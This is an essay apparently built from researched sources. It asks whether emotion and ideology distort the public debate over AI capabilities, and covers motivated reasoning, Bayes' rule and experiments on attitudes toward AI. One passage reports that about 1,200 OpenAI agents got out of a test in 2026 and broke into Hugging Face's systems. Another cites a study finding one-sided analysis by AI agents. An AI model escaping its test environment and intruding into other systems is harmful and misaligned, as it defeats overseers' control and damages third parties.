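# Emotion, ideology and interest in the debate about what AI can and cannot do

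## What is disputed when people call the AI debate emotional or ideological

People disagree about what artificial intelligence (AI) can do, and many attribute the disagreement to the other side's feelings, politics or finances. Those who welcome AI accuse doubters of fear or wounded pride, while doubters accuse believers of salesmanship or faith. The two sides are disputing factual claims, which include capability claims (that a named AI system can do a stated task under stated conditions) and limitation claims (that a system, or a whole class of systems, fails at a task or cannot do it in principle). Calling a position emotional or ideological is a claim about why someone holds it, not about whether it is true.

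### The charge from each side

Louis Rosenberg, a computer scientist who heads the company Unanimous AI, accused doubters of denial in *The rise of AI denialism* (2025). He wrote that society is entering denial, the first stage of grief, because humans may soon lose their cognitive supremacy to machines. In a companion essay for VentureBeat, he describes how commentators declared that progress had stalled and that AI output was "slop" after OpenAI's model GPT-5 met mixed reviews in the summer of 2025. He answers that the systems were far ahead of what most computer scientists had predicted five years earlier, and cites survey figures showing that a fifth of organisations already drew value from generative AI and 85% had raised their AI investment that year. He considers this evidence so strong that he infers the opposite belief must be a "societal defense mechanism". But he offers no evidence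 about the doubters' state of mind, and investment figures reflect firms' hopes as well as what the systems do. Rosenberg has also warned for over a decade about superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, so he is not simply an AI enthusiast.

The philosopher Benjamin Bratton had worked out the grief comparison more fully a year earlier in *The Five Stages Of AI Grief*, which sorts Western reactions to AI into denial, anger, bargaining, depression and acceptance. He classes ethics boards and regulation as bargaining and predictions of human extinction as depression. He calls this a typology, not a diagnosis. Unlike Rosenberg, he concedes that doubt is the right first response to something apparently unprecedented, and that precise refutations of older methods helped bring about the present ones. Still, his scheme counts every response short of acceptance as grief, so it treats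 any objection from a critic as a symptom.

In *The Peculiar Persistence of the AI Denialists*, Mounk describes three forms of denial. The first is that AI is incompetent. He replies that chatbots rival all but the most gifted people in most fields, though he grants that they make up quotations. The second is that AI only matches patterns and is therefore a "stochastic parrot", a 2021 paper's phrase for a program that strings words together by probability without understanding them. Mounk accepts that the systems work by prediction but doesn't think this negates what they accomplish, and he suspects that human thought rests on pattern-matching too. The third is that AI has no great economic effect. He argues that large productivity gains will come only after firms and professions change how they organise themselves, and that in medicine, regulation and professional interests slow adoption.

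"Denial" fits some of these three better than others. Whether chatbots are incompetent is a factual question about existing products. On the economy, Mounk himself wrote that AI had not yet caused mass disruption of office work or delivered the promised productivity gains, so he and the "denialist" agreed about what had happened so far but not about what would come next. His most vivid example is the New Yorker writer Jia Tolentino, who called AI "frankly gross" and said she had never used ChatGPT. She also complained that it hallucinates, meaning that it presents falsehoods as facts. Her disgust may well have made that fault stand out more to her, but the fault was real, and Mounk had encountered it himself.

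Richard Stevens, a lawyer, replied to Rosenberg in Mind Matters' *Heavens! Are You an AI Denialist?* (2026) that denialism means rejecting established facts, whereas the denial in the stages of grief is a way of coping with something painful. Rosenberg shifts from one sense to the other and names no actual denier. Stevens's distinction is a good one, though he also has a stake in the debate, since the Discovery Institute centre that publishes Mind Matters promotes belief in human exceptionalism.

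Critics of the industry direct the same charge at it. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, argues that the term "artificial intelligence" has been marketing since the Dartmouth summer project of 1956. On her account, John McCarthy and his colleagues needed a name that would tie together unrelated research problems, appeal to a funder and set them apart from the rival field of cybernetics. Bender, a linguist and co-author of the "parrots" paper, argues that the label still misleads because it covers programs that predict protein shapes, play chess, match faces and generate text, and so suggests that these separate, purpose-built systems are one flexible learner. She told National Geographic that companies use "AI" to mean "venture capitalists, please give us money", as Tech Policy Lab's *Science fiction AI is nowhere near reality* (2026) reports.

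Her history is about a word, and a word chosen to raise money can still describe technology that works. Her point about separate systems holds for only part of her list. Protein predictors are separate programs, but a single language model now translates, writes software and works on mathematical proofs. The economist Brad DeLong made a related complaint in *Notes on the Berkeley "The AI Con" Book Launch Event* (2025), writing that the panel at the event for Bender's book agreed on what AI was not but said very little about what it is.

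In MIT Technology Review's *How AGI became the most consequential conspiracy theory of our time* (2025), the journalist Will Douglas Heaven criticized belief in artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that could match people across most mental tasks. He observed that when GPT-5 disappointed its admirers, they pushed back their predicted date for AGI rather than question whether it was attainable. He allowed that they might be right, and he did not dismiss the technical results. Rosenberg diagnosed denial in the public from the same product launch. Heaven and Rosenberg each took the opposing side's reaction to GPT-5 as a sign of wishful thinking, and the launch alone cannot show which of them was right.

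The risk-concerned, who think AI is or will be very capable and therefore dangerous, make their own version of this accusation. In *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, published in the left-wing magazine The Nation, Futrelle (2026) applies the word "denier" to those who dismiss the danger. The risk-concerned are also accused. In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Johnston (2026) describes social media accounts that call their warnings a paid influence campaign, and replies that industry insiders with their own motives are promoting that story.

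### Four kinds of statement

Public argument about AI mixes four kinds of statement, which need different support: what a system does now, what such systems can do in principle, what they will do later, and whether they are good. A test can settle whether a particular model translates a contract accurately. A claim that something is impossible in principle needs a theory of the limit. One clear success refutes such a claim if it names a task, but if it names an inner quality such as understanding, no success refutes it until someone says what would count as understanding. Bender and Inie (2026), in *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'*, make a claim of the latter kind when they call the systems "fundamentally different from human cognition". Forecasts can't be checked until their date arrives. A judgement that AI is good or bad depends on facts about its effects and on what a person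 values, which benchmarks don't measure.

A single phrase can easily combine different kinds of claim. In the lecture *Resisting Dehumanization in the Age of "AI"*, Bender (2026) used "AI" partly for the products sold under that name and partly for the "ideology" that automating intelligence is possible and valuable. A person could think it possible and still deplore it. In *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?*, Luccioni and LaCroix (2026) point out that speakers use "AI" for methods, individual models, applications and speculative future systems, and shift between these without notice, so a claim about one need not apply to another. They also argue that the term lends prestige and suggests intelligence, so people who use it to describe a product are often praising the product as well.

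The philosopher Dan Williams is confident about AI on some of these questions and sceptical on others. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, accepts that today's systems are highly capable, refuses to call them parrots, and sees no barrier in principle to machines replicating human abilities. Yet he doubts the forecast that AI will soon automate its own development, become superintelligent and transform the world within a few years. He is sceptical only about speed and scale, and he thinks the possibility that he is wrong should weigh heavily in public decisions. He could hold all these views whether or not he welcomed the technology. Sharon Goldman, who covers AI for Fortune, wrote in December 2025 that she found the technology "incredibly impressive" and used it every day, but also that public scepticism was a rational response to what people stood to lose.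 Some answers do depend on others, since anything a system does now or will do later must be possible in principle. Otherwise, a person can combine the answers freely, and can approve or disapprove of AI whatever their other answers are.

Confusing past limits with present ones does as much damage, because the systems change so fast. By late 2026 AI could do things that are not considered in most of the essays above. Software tasks can be measured by how long they take skilled people, and Williams reports that, by this measure, the length of task that the best systems complete half the time has doubled every three to four months since 2024. In 2026 AI systems found thousands of unknown security flaws in widely used software, and in November a mathematician at Anthropic, working with the company's model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics.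 AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, have also shown unwanted abilities. Futrelle recounts how some 1,200 of OpenAI's agents got out of a test in the summer of 2026 and together broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Completing tasks half the time does not show that AI is reliable, and these feats do not show that it does every ordinary job well. But a claim about AI's limits from 2020, 2023 or even 2025 describes the systems of that time, and anyone who repeats it now needs a new test to support it.

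### Why two camps are too few

In December 2024 the technology journalist Casey Newton divided AI's critics into two camps in Platformer's *The phony comforts of AI skepticism*. According to Newton, outside critics think AI "is fake and sucks", while those who build or study it think it is "real and dangerous", a view he shared. As evidence that AI is real, he cited ChatGPT's 300 million weekly users, the industry's planned spending and a file of new uses, such as detecting tuberculosis from a patient's voice. He called the expectation that AI would soon disappear a phony comfort. "Fake" is a statement about capability and "sucks" is a verdict, so his label for the outside critics combines two of the four kinds. His division also leaves out AI's enthusiasts.

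Benjamin Riley, who writes on AI and education and counts himself a sceptic, objected to Newton's description within days in *Who and What comprise AI Skepticism?* (Riley, 2024). He described about nine groups, considered for nearly all of them whether they thought AI was fake or that it sucked, and almost always concluded that they did not. The cognitive scientists on his list doubt that larger language models will produce AGI, but many of them expect it by other routes. Teachers worry because the tools work well enough to tempt students to hand over their thinking. Only a wing of "neo-Luddite" commentators came close to Newton's description. Riley sorted friends and allies by his own reading of them, without a survey, so his list is weak evidence about the wider public. One of those he listed, the programmer Simon Willison, agreed with his placing and thought "technical AI skeptic" sounded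 right (Willison, 2024).

The psychologist Gary Marcus, whom Newton had treated as the leading voice of "fake and sucks", also rejected the division. His reply, *Hard-forked! Casey Newton's distorted portrait of Gary Marcus and AI skepticism*, called it a false dichotomy because sceptics document AI's risks too. Part of their dispute is factual and doesn't depend on anyone's motives. Newton noted that GPT-4 solved the problems Marcus had used to expose flaws in earlier models. Marcus replied that developers may have trained GPT-4 on those examples, and that a system can learn the published cases and still fail on slight variations. Testing it on new problems of the same type would help to settle the question.

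A picture with three groups does better. *The "public debate" about AI is confusing for the general public*, a 2023 essay on the forum LessWrong, separates "boosters", "doomers" and "realists", who correspond roughly to enthusiasts, the risk-concerned and sceptics. On each large question two of them side against the third:

| Position | Who tends to hold it | Who tends to reject it |
|---|---|---|
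| AI poses serious risks that its promoters play down | Sceptics and the risk-concerned | Enthusiasts |
| Human extinction should not be a leading worry now | Sceptics and enthusiasts | The risk-concerned |
| Something like AGI may arrive within a few years | Enthusiasts and the risk-concerned | Sceptics |

The essay's example is the 2023 Munk Debate on whether AI threatens humanity's existence. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark argued that it does. Yann LeCun and Melanie Mitchell argued against them for nearly opposite reasons. LeCun expected great benefits and treated the dangers as engineering problems, while Mitchell doubted that AI could become so powerful in the near term.

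Dividing the debate into three groups is still a simplification. Readers of the essay pointed out that the heads of the leading AI companies warn of catastrophe and build the technology anyway, and its author agreed that the scheme sorts positions better than people. People hostile to AI also differ among themselves. Schneier (2023), in *AI Risks*, distinguished "doomsayers", who focus on the far future, from "reformers", who are concerned with racist policing and with hiring software that marks down women's résumés. The last row of the table is the important one for the charge of bias. Enthusiasts and the risk-concerned feel very differently about powerful AI but make similar estimates of how soon it may come, so a person's feelings about AI do not by themselves show how capable that person thinks it is.

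### Two questions about attitudes

Insults aside, the charge that the AI debate is emotional or ideological raises two questions that evidence can address. The first is whether people's attitudes toward AI change their judgements of what it can do. If they do, the second is whether this also changes how people receive claims about AI's limitations, so that those who dislike AI more readily believe and repeat news of a failure, while those who welcome it dismiss the same news. Both questions apply equally to hopeful people reading claims about AI's capabilities. Psychologists use the term motivated reasoning for handling evidence so as to reach a conclusion one wants. Whether the political left is especially prone to motivated reasoning about AI is a separate dispute.

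People who dislike AI may also rate it as weak, but this does not show that the dislike caused the rating. Someone who has watched a chatbot invent references may dislike it for that reason, in which case the judgement came first. The two may also share a cause. A person whose employer has forced a poor tool on the office has grounds for both a low opinion of the software and resentment.

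## How to tell motivated reasoning from disagreement over evidence

Anyone who claims that feelings have distorted a judgement about AI needs some idea of what the judgement would have been without them. Psychologists have defined this distortion, and probability theory offers a standard for measuring it. By that standard, much of what looks like wishful thinking in an opponent could also be honest reasoning from different prior beliefs.

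### Kunda's account

The usual definition of motivated reasoning goes back to the psychologist Kunda's *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990). She defined a motive as any wish or preference about the outcome of reasoning. People with an accuracy goal want the right answer, whatever it is, while people with a directional goal want one particular answer. Kunda counted reasoning under either goal as motivated, but researchers now mostly use the term for cases in which a directional goal outweighs the wish to be accurate (Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller, *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning*, 2025).

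Kunda argues that people accept a conclusion they want only if they can build a case for it that would persuade a neutral observer. They search memory for facts and rules that favour the conclusion, without noticing that the search is lopsided. For example, an enthusiast who wants a model to be good at legal research accurately remembers the brief it drafted well, while a sceptic just as accurately remembers the court case it made up.

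Motivated reasoning can bias a person's judgement without making them ignore the evidence. In an experiment by Kunda and B. R. Sherman, participants read a detailed study of caffeine and a serious disease. Those with reason to dislike the result, such as heavy caffeine consumers who read that caffeine made the disease worse, named fewer strengths in the method and rated it as less sound. But they still rated its strong parts above its weak ones. A person with a motive can therefore still have a good argument.

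### Bayes' rule

The standard of comparison is Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability that gives how far a piece of evidence should move a belief. Its simplest form uses odds, meaning the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior is how probable a person thinks a claim is before seeing the evidence, and the posterior is how probable they think it is afterwards. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false.

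Suppose an enthusiast thinks there is an 80% chance that a model can do a particular task, and a sceptic thinks there is a 20% chance. Their odds are 4 to 1 and 1 to 4. The model then fails a test. A model that can do the task would fail this test one time in five, perhaps because of a badly worded prompt, and a model that cannot would fail it four times in five. The failure is therefore four times as likely if the model cannot do the task, and this likelihood ratio of 1/4 multiplies both people's odds. The enthusiast's odds fall to 1 to 1, or 50%, and the sceptic's to 1 to 16, or about 6%.

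Both reasoned correctly, and they still disagree. The sceptic may wonder how anyone can give even odds to a model that has just failed, and the enthusiast may think the sceptic's mind was made up all along. Yet each of them divided their odds by exactly four. Further failures would bring them together, provided that the tests are independent of one another:

| Belief that the model can do the task | Before | After one failure | After two | After three |
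|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enthusiast | 80% | 50% | 20% | 6% |
| Sceptic | 20% | 6% | 1.5% | 0.4% |

After two failures the enthusiast stands where the sceptic began. Passes would work the same way in the other direction.

### Why honest readers trust the same study differently

In that example, both people agreed on how strong the test was as evidence. Public arguments are more often about whether to trust a study at all. Different priors alone can lead people to disagree about that, so dismissing a study doesn't prove bias, though the other side often cites it as proof.

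Suppose an enthusiast and a sceptic both think a source has a 50% chance of being reliable. A reliable source gives the right answer about the model 95% of the time, and an unreliable one reports success or failure at random. The source now reports that the model cannot do the task. The enthusiast had thought there was an 80% chance that it could, and so expected a reliable source to report failure only 23% of the time (0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.95). Because a random source reports failure 50% of the time, the enthusiast now trusts the source less. The sceptic expected a reliable source to report failure 77% of the time, and so trusts it more.

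| | Enthusiast | Sceptic |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the source before the report | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Trust in the source after it reports failure | 0.32 | 0.61 |
| Belief in the capability before the report | 80% | 20% |
| Belief in the capability after the report | 60% | 9% |

This calculation doesn't depend on what either reader wants to be true. Both gave the report the same likelihood ratio, about 2.6 to 1 against the claim, and lowered their estimates accordingly. The enthusiast now trusts the source about half as much as the sceptic does, which an onlooker could easily mistake for an excuse to ignore the report. If the source had reported success, the two trust figures would have been swapped.

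An honest discount of this kind also shrinks as consistent reports accumulate. If the same source reports failure in two further, separate tests, it becomes less likely that its reports are random. The enthusiast's trust in the source rises to 0.58, higher than at the start, and belief in the capability drops to 34%.

### The identification problem

Kunda recounts that in the 1970s, critics of psychological research on motivated reasoning argued that every supposed case might reflect only what people already believed. For example, a 1965 study found that smokers were less persuaded than non-smokers by the US Surgeon General's report on smoking. The smokers had a reason to want the report to be wrong, but they may also have already believed that smoking was fairly safe.

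The political scientists Druckman and McGrath (2018), in *The Evidence for Motivated Reasoning In Climate Change Preference Formation*, found the same gap in research on climate opinion. People choose media that share their views, partisans' views move further apart, and some readers reject a scientific report outright. Researchers often cite each of these as motivated reasoning, but Druckman and McGrath argue that people who want only the truth would do the same if they disagreed about which sources to believe. Researchers therefore cannot tell from these behaviors which process was at work.

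*The Fake News Effect* (Thaler, 2020) describes motivated reasoning as Bayes' rule with an extra factor that raises the odds of whatever a person would like to be true. Take the enthusiast who starts at 80% and sees the failed test, which counts 4 to 1 against the model. If a wish doubles the odds in the model's favour, the enthusiast ends at 67% instead of 50%. An enthusiast with no such wish who thinks the test counts only 2 to 1 also ends at 67%, as does one who accepts the 4 to 1 but started at 89%. An observer who knows only the final figure cannot tell these three people apart.

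Druckman and McGrath's criterion for accuracy-minded readers is too strict. It allows other beliefs, such as a general trust in scientists, to affect how these readers rate a study, but not their belief about the question at issue. The enthusiast's trust in the source fell from 0.5 to 0.32 because of a belief about the question at issue, and the fall was correct. However, motives can also distort judgments about whether a source or its evidence is sound. In *The Distortion of Related Beliefs*, Little models people who protect one core belief by distorting others connected with it, including beliefs about the soundness of evidence. A sceptic who does not want a model to have passed an exam may become convinced that the questions leaked into its training data, and this suspicion can be true even if it is motivated.

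Common experiments on politics also cannot easily separate motivated reasoning from disagreement over evidence. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020) criticise two of them in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*. In one, researchers describe the same study to everyone but switch its result, so that it agrees with some readers' existing attitudes and contradicts others'. In the other, they attribute the same information to a friendly or a hostile party. Either change alters more than the reader's motive. A surprising result is itself some evidence that a study went wrong, and a party's endorsement carries information for anyone who thinks that party is usually right.

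A motive may also have shaped a person's prior before the experiment begins. *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?* (Little and Nunnari, 2025) points out that if the motive affected only the prior, it is almost impossible to detect, because the person then responds to every new fact as an honest reasoner would. The enthusiast's 80% may have come from years of using such models or from hope, and the calculation is the same either way. The paper adds that this bias does less harm in the long run, since people who update properly converge as evidence accumulates.

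Philosophers and psychologists also disagree about when it is reasonable to rely on a prior belief. Hutmacher and colleagues describe two positions. One is that readers may reasonably expect flaws in evidence that contradicts what they have good reason to believe. The other is that a study's quality doesn't depend on its result, so readers should rate it the same whichever way it came out. The choice between these positions depends partly on how a person acquired the prior belief. An experiment can show which rule people follow, but not which they ought to follow.

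### Experiments that can separate the two

Researchers can help separate motivated reasoning from disagreement over evidence by varying people's motives while holding the information fixed. Kunda did something close to this in 1987 with an article claiming that caffeine was risky for women. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine found the article less convincing than women who consumed little. Men, who were not at risk, showed no such difference, and neither did women when the article described the danger as mild. Prior beliefs alone do not easily explain this pattern, although Kunda could only presume that the men's prior beliefs about caffeine matched the women's.

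Thaler's own experiment went further by giving participants no useful information. He asked about 1,000 Americans factual questions on subjects such as crime, climate and gun laws. For each question, they gave a figure that they thought was equally likely to be too high or too low. They then saw a message saying that the true answer was above or below that figure. The message came at random from a source that was always right or one that was always wrong, and participants had to judge which. Because they considered both directions equally likely, neither message gave a Bayesian any reason to trust or distrust the source. Still, they thought messages favouring their party were 9 percentage points more likely to be true than messages against it. Trust in messages on neutral topics, included as a placebo, was between the two. Thaler repeated the result a year later with new participants. The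 effect is moderate, but it is hard to explain unless participants wanted the favourable messages to be true.

Little and Nunnari used a different property of Bayes' rule. The rule multiplies numbers whose order doesn't affect the product, so the order in which people learn a set of facts should not change what they end up believing. In their first study, 1,500 Democrats and Republicans judged real ballot measures that had supporters in both parties. Each participant saw an endorsement from one party and a reason for or against the measure, in random order. Support was about 12 points higher when the endorsement came from the participant's own party rather than the other one, which a critic might well call tribal. But the endorsement had no larger effect when it came first, so Little and Nunnari found no sign that it biased how people interpreted the reasons. They had chosen measures without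 a strong party identity, which may be why their result differs from Thaler's.

In Little and Nunnari's second study, participants wrote an argument for a randomly assigned side. Those told to argue in favour ended up about 7 points more supportive than those told to argue against, even when they learned their side only after reading the evidence. Learning it beforehand widened the gap by another 4.7 points. Little and Nunnari suggest that motivated reasoning may be a bigger problem among politicians and activists than among ordinary voters. If this carries over to AI, executives, columnists and researchers who publicly defend a position on it may be more prone to motivated reasoning than their readers.

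Another design compares how much people say a fact would change their views with how much it does. Lilley and Wheaton (2024), in *Are Preconceptions Postconceptions?*, asked some of their 2,000 participants what they would think about a political issue if a certain fact were true, and told others that it was true. The first group said the fact would change their views considerably. The second group's views were not statistically different from those of people who had been told nothing. This gap was widest for facts that went against the participants' ideology. People could produce a gap by misjudging how persuadable they are, but that would not obviously make it wider for facts that challenge their ideology. Stating a view in advance narrowed the gap on that question but not on a closely related one.

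Paying people for correct answers, or asking them to justify themselves, gives them a stronger motive to be accurate. Druckman and McGrath describe an experiment on a US energy law in which participants normally backed the law if their own party endorsed it and opposed the same law if the other party did. When the researchers told participants they would have to justify their position, the effect of the endorsements disappeared. Hutmacher and colleagues conclude that accuracy incentives reduce motivated reasoning to some extent. But people sometimes give survey answers they don't believe to show support for their side, so payment may change their answers without changing their beliefs.

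Researchers can also measure wishes and prior beliefs separately. In a 2024 study reported by Hutmacher and colleagues, Celniker and Ditto asked participants whether they thought a policy worked and whether they supported it. Participants then judged the method of an invented study, and only some of them knew its result. Both beliefs and wishes contributed to bias in these judgments. Still, people may believe a policy works because they like it, or like it because they believe it works. The German experiments on AI described in the next section partly address this problem by using a table of figures with one correct reading.

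Researchers can inspect how an AI agent reached its answer as well as the answer itself. In *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents*, Yang (2026) gave four agents invented medical records in which an exposure raised the risk of throat cancer. The numbers were identical each time, but the exposure was labelled alcohol, "exposure X" or COVID-19 vaccination. The agents found harm most often for alcohol and least often for vaccination, in line with priors Yang had measured beforehand. Yang does not count this pattern as motivated reasoning, because a Bayesian reasoner could produce it. To test for motivated reasoning, Yang searched the agents' recorded code and reasoning for one-sided analysis and found suggestive evidence, clearest in the medical task. Yang's definition is looser than Kunda's because it requires selective handling of evidence but not a desire for a particular conclusion.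 When people ask an AI system to settle a dispute about AI, its priors will probably influence the answer.

Overall, this research supports a real but limited effect of motivated reasoning. *Bayesian or biased?* compared people's updated political beliefs with a Bayesian benchmark. It found little evidence that analytic thinkers strayed further from the benchmark in their own side's favour, and they generally came closer to it than others did. This gives little support to the suspicion that clever people in the AI debate are merely better at rationalising.

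### What a motive does to a claim

Even when a motive has been established, rejecting a claim because of where it came from is the genetic fallacy. A sceptic who fears for their job may be right that a model writes poor contracts, and an enthusiast who owns shares in its maker may be right that it writes good ones. Running the model on contracts would settle the matter.

A person's motives affect how much their word should count as evidence. Suppose there is a 95% chance that a company would announce that its model works if it does, and a 90% chance if it doesn't. The announcement has a likelihood ratio of about 1.06, so it should raise a listener's confidence that the model works from 50% to only about 51%. The announcement is weak evidence, but it gives no reason to think that the model fails. If the company publishes the test and outsiders can rerun it, they no longer have to rely on its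 word. The same arithmetic applies to a critic who would report failure whatever happened.

A rule against ever mentioning motives would mislead people. Most readers cannot repeat an experiment and must rely on testimony, and hiding a witness's interest makes that testimony look stronger than it is. Ten engineers with the same stake in a product may also make the same mistake for the same reason, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among ten people who reached their conclusions independently. A known motive is a fair reason to check a claim more carefully, as long as the checker would do the same for a motive on the other side.

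Rosenberg and Heaven both based accusations of bias on reactions to GPT-5, but those reactions do not meet this standard. Someone already confident that AGI is possible should respond to one weak product by expecting AGI later rather than abandon the idea, because such a product is almost as likely if AGI is ten years away as if it is impossible. Someone who expected progress to stall could just as reasonably see the launch as confirming that view. It would be better evidence of bias if a reader said twenty questions were too few when a model passed a test, then cited a failure on a different set of twenty. A firm prior may justify doubting the pass, but it does not justify treating twenty questions as too few in one case and enough in the other.

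Believing that the other side is biased can lead people to discount evidence. Suppose the enthusiast now thinks that the source that reported failure, if unreliable, is hostile and always reports failure. One report lowers the enthusiast's belief in the capability from 80% to 68%. After three reports it is still at 68%, while trust in the source has fallen to 0.15. The enthusiast has followed Bayes' rule throughout. A sceptic who assumes that an unreliable company always reports success would be just as hard to persuade with good news. Anyone who makes this accusation of bias therefore needs evidence from outside the disputed reports.

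Accusations also affect the people who receive them. The newsletter essay *The Fairest Test* describes experiments that tailored counterarguments to each participant's reasons for a deeply held view. Mild counterarguments made people less certain of that view, while vitriolic ones pushed them further towards it.

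## How attitudes toward AI change the way people read performance data

Researchers can test whether attitudes affect how people take in evidence about AI by showing them results that have only one correct reading. Hemesath and Tepe (2025), in *Motivated reasoning about artificial intelligence in public policy*, did this in two online experiments with German adults. They preregistered both, publishing their hypotheses and methods beforehand. The first, with 1,692 participants, was about residents' parking permits. The second, with 2,464, was about self-driving cars and forecasts of whether prisoners would reoffend after early release.

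### The German experiments

Participants began by answering questions about AI. Most of these came from a standard scale of positive and negative attitudes, and a few asked how far the state should regulate the technology. Each participant then read about a supposed evaluation study and saw its results. One version of the permit table contained these figures, except that participants had to work out the last column for themselves:

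| Who processed the application | Satisfied applicants | Dissatisfied applicants | Share satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialised clerks | 348 | 98 | 78% |
| AI system | 202 | 41 | 83% |

The AI system does better here because a larger share of its applicants were satisfied, although the clerks had more satisfied applicants because the table includes far more of their applicants in total. Anyone who compares only the numbers of satisfied applicants will wrongly choose the clerks. Other participants saw the same figures with the labels switched, so that the clerks did better. A placebo group saw the figures labelled "Municipality A" and "Municipality B", so that opinions of AI could not affect how they read them.

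For someone who likes AI, a table in which the AI system wins is congenial evidence, and one in which the clerks win is uncongenial. For someone who dislikes AI it is the other way round. Hemesath and Tepe compared how often people chose the correct answer in each situation with how often the placebo group did:

| Case | Figures strongly congenial to attitudes | Figures strongly uncongenial to attitudes |
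|---|---|---|
| Parking permits | About 20 points more often correct | More than 20 points less often correct |
| Self-driving cars | Similar rise | Similar fall |
| Reoffending forecasts | No significant difference | Similarly strong fall |

These effects are for people whose attitudes agreed or clashed most strongly with the correct answer, and they were smaller for people in between. In the permit and car cases, attitudes to AI made no difference to accuracy in the placebo group, which rules out the explanation that people with one attitude are better at arithmetic.

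Views on regulation mattered less. They had a clear effect only in the reoffending case, where figures that conflicted with those views lowered accuracy by up to 15 points. This part of the analysis uses only one statement, that government should regulate AI more strictly, because answers to the regulation questions hardly correlated with one another. When Hemesath and Tepe instead used the statement that each person should judge AI's benefits and drawbacks for themselves, the effects were stronger. Regulatory views may therefore matter more than the main results suggest.

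The main analysis also pools people who like AI with people who dislike it. It shows that, in the combined group, attitudes toward AI were associated with wrong answers about tables that conflicted with those attitudes, but it does not show which side did worse.

### Misreading a table or not reading it

In the permit study, participants chose the correct one of two answers only 52% of the time on average, while guessing would have given 50%. Many may have based their answer on what they already thought of AI, without reading the table.

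Participants who skip the table could produce the published pattern on their own. Suppose that 40 of every 100 do so. Under neutral labels they guess, and about 20 of them are right. When the labels mention AI, those with strong attitudes pick the side they favour, so all 40 are right if that side won and none are right if it lost. Accuracy therefore rises or falls by 20 percentage points, although nobody has misread a number.

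If skipping were the whole explanation, the effect should appear mainly among people who answered quickly. Hemesath and Tepe divided participants by response time and found broadly similar effects in both groups, although the groups were small and the results in the permit study were more erratic. Participants did better in the second experiment, choosing correctly 66% of the time for cars and 61% for reoffending, but attitudes still affected their answers. The higher scores don't prove they calculated more. The reoffending table used the same numbers as the permit table, but its introduction drew attention to the bad outcomes, and the row with fewer bad outcomes was always the correct one, so participants could answer correctly by looking only at the right column.

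Depending on how the answers were worded, participants could choose the wrong one without misreading the table. This was not so in the permit study, which asked which service applicants had rated better. The table settles that question, yet participants answered it less accurately than those in the other two cases. There, they chose between general statements, such as that self-driving cars are more reliable than conventional ones. Someone could calculate correctly and still think that 128 test drives do not outweigh everything else they know about cars. In the forecasting case, a gap of five percentage points on these numbers would arise by chance about one time in ten even if the AI system and the psychiatrists were equally good, so a reader with firm prior doubts about the AI system could honestly choose the psychiatrists. Hemesath and Tepe concede that participants may have treated the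 tables as signals from a source they could discount, and propose varying the source in future experiments.

Another difficulty is that the attitude scale covers beliefs as well as feelings. Its positive half includes the view that AI improves performance, and its negative half includes the view that AI makes errors. A person with a high negative score may feel uneasy about AI, or may just believe that it is unreliable. The experiments are good evidence that people's existing views of AI affect what they report from new data, but they don't show how much of this effect comes from what people want to be true. In the second experiment, some of it may have come from people honestly relying on their prior beliefs, which can look like bias.

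### The same work under different labels

Most people judge AI by what it produces and never see a table of test results. Cun, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *A perceptual bias of AI Logical Argumentation Ability in Writing*, asked 129 students at the Harbin Institute of Technology in Shenzhen to rate the logic of two unlabelled passages. Both came from drafts of one student's paper about critical thinking among Chinese children. A chatbot made by the Chinese company Baidu wrote the first, and the student wrote the second. The AI passage was well organised but cited invented research, while the student's was lively and full of familiar examples but poorly argued.

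In a study by Cun and colleagues, about 54% of participants rated a student's passage higher than an AI's, and about 25% preferred the AI's. Participants who preferred the AI's passage often praised its evidence without noticing that the evidence was invented, while those who preferred the student's tended to mistake fluency for logic. The researchers conclude that people's preconceptions about AI's reasoning shape their ratings.

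The evidence for that conclusion is weak. With a single pair of passages, nobody can tell whether the ratings reflect an opinion of AI or a taste for tidy structure or vivid examples. The passages were unlabelled, but the grading was not blind, since at least 90% of participants correctly identified the AI passage. The students also gave their opinions of AI writing after they had rated the passages, so the ratings may have shaped the opinions. In a follow-up with 233 volunteers, Cun and colleagues report that views of AI's logic predicted the ratings. Unless the columns are mislabelled, their averages contradict the claim, because participants who scored the AI passage higher had a lower opinion of AI's logic (3.46 on a six-point scale) than those who scored it lower (3.76).

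Some experiments give everyone the same text and change only the stated author, so differences between texts can't explain the results. Early experiments of this kind found little effect. In *Art-ificial Intelligence* (Raj, Berg and Seamans, 2023), disclosing that AI had helped to create a text had no meaningful effect on how people evaluated it. But in the later *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty*, which covers 16 preregistered experiments with 27,491 participants, the same three researchers found that people rated creative writing lower when they believed that an AI model had written it or helped to write it. The drop averaged 6.2%, according to Michigan Ross, Berg's business school. An effect of that size is easy to miss in a small study, though attitudes may also have changed after 2023.

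The lower marks were linked to a sense that the AI-labelled writing was less authentic. Finding a poem less authentic is a reason to like it less, but hardly a judgement that a machine cannot write one. Raj makes a similar point in PsyPost's *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence*, stressing that the experiments did not measure how good AI writing is, because the text never varied.

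More recent studies disagree about whether the average penalty exists. In *Know Your Author*, Todasco and Cesare (2026) gave each of 254 Americans one of two very short stories written by Claude, with a human author's name, Claude's name or no name. On a seven-point scale combining creativity, enjoyment, originality and willingness to recommend, the stories averaged 4.72 with the human name, 4.52 with Claude's and 4.37 with no name. These differences were too small to distinguish from chance, and the study was too small to detect an effect of a few per cent.

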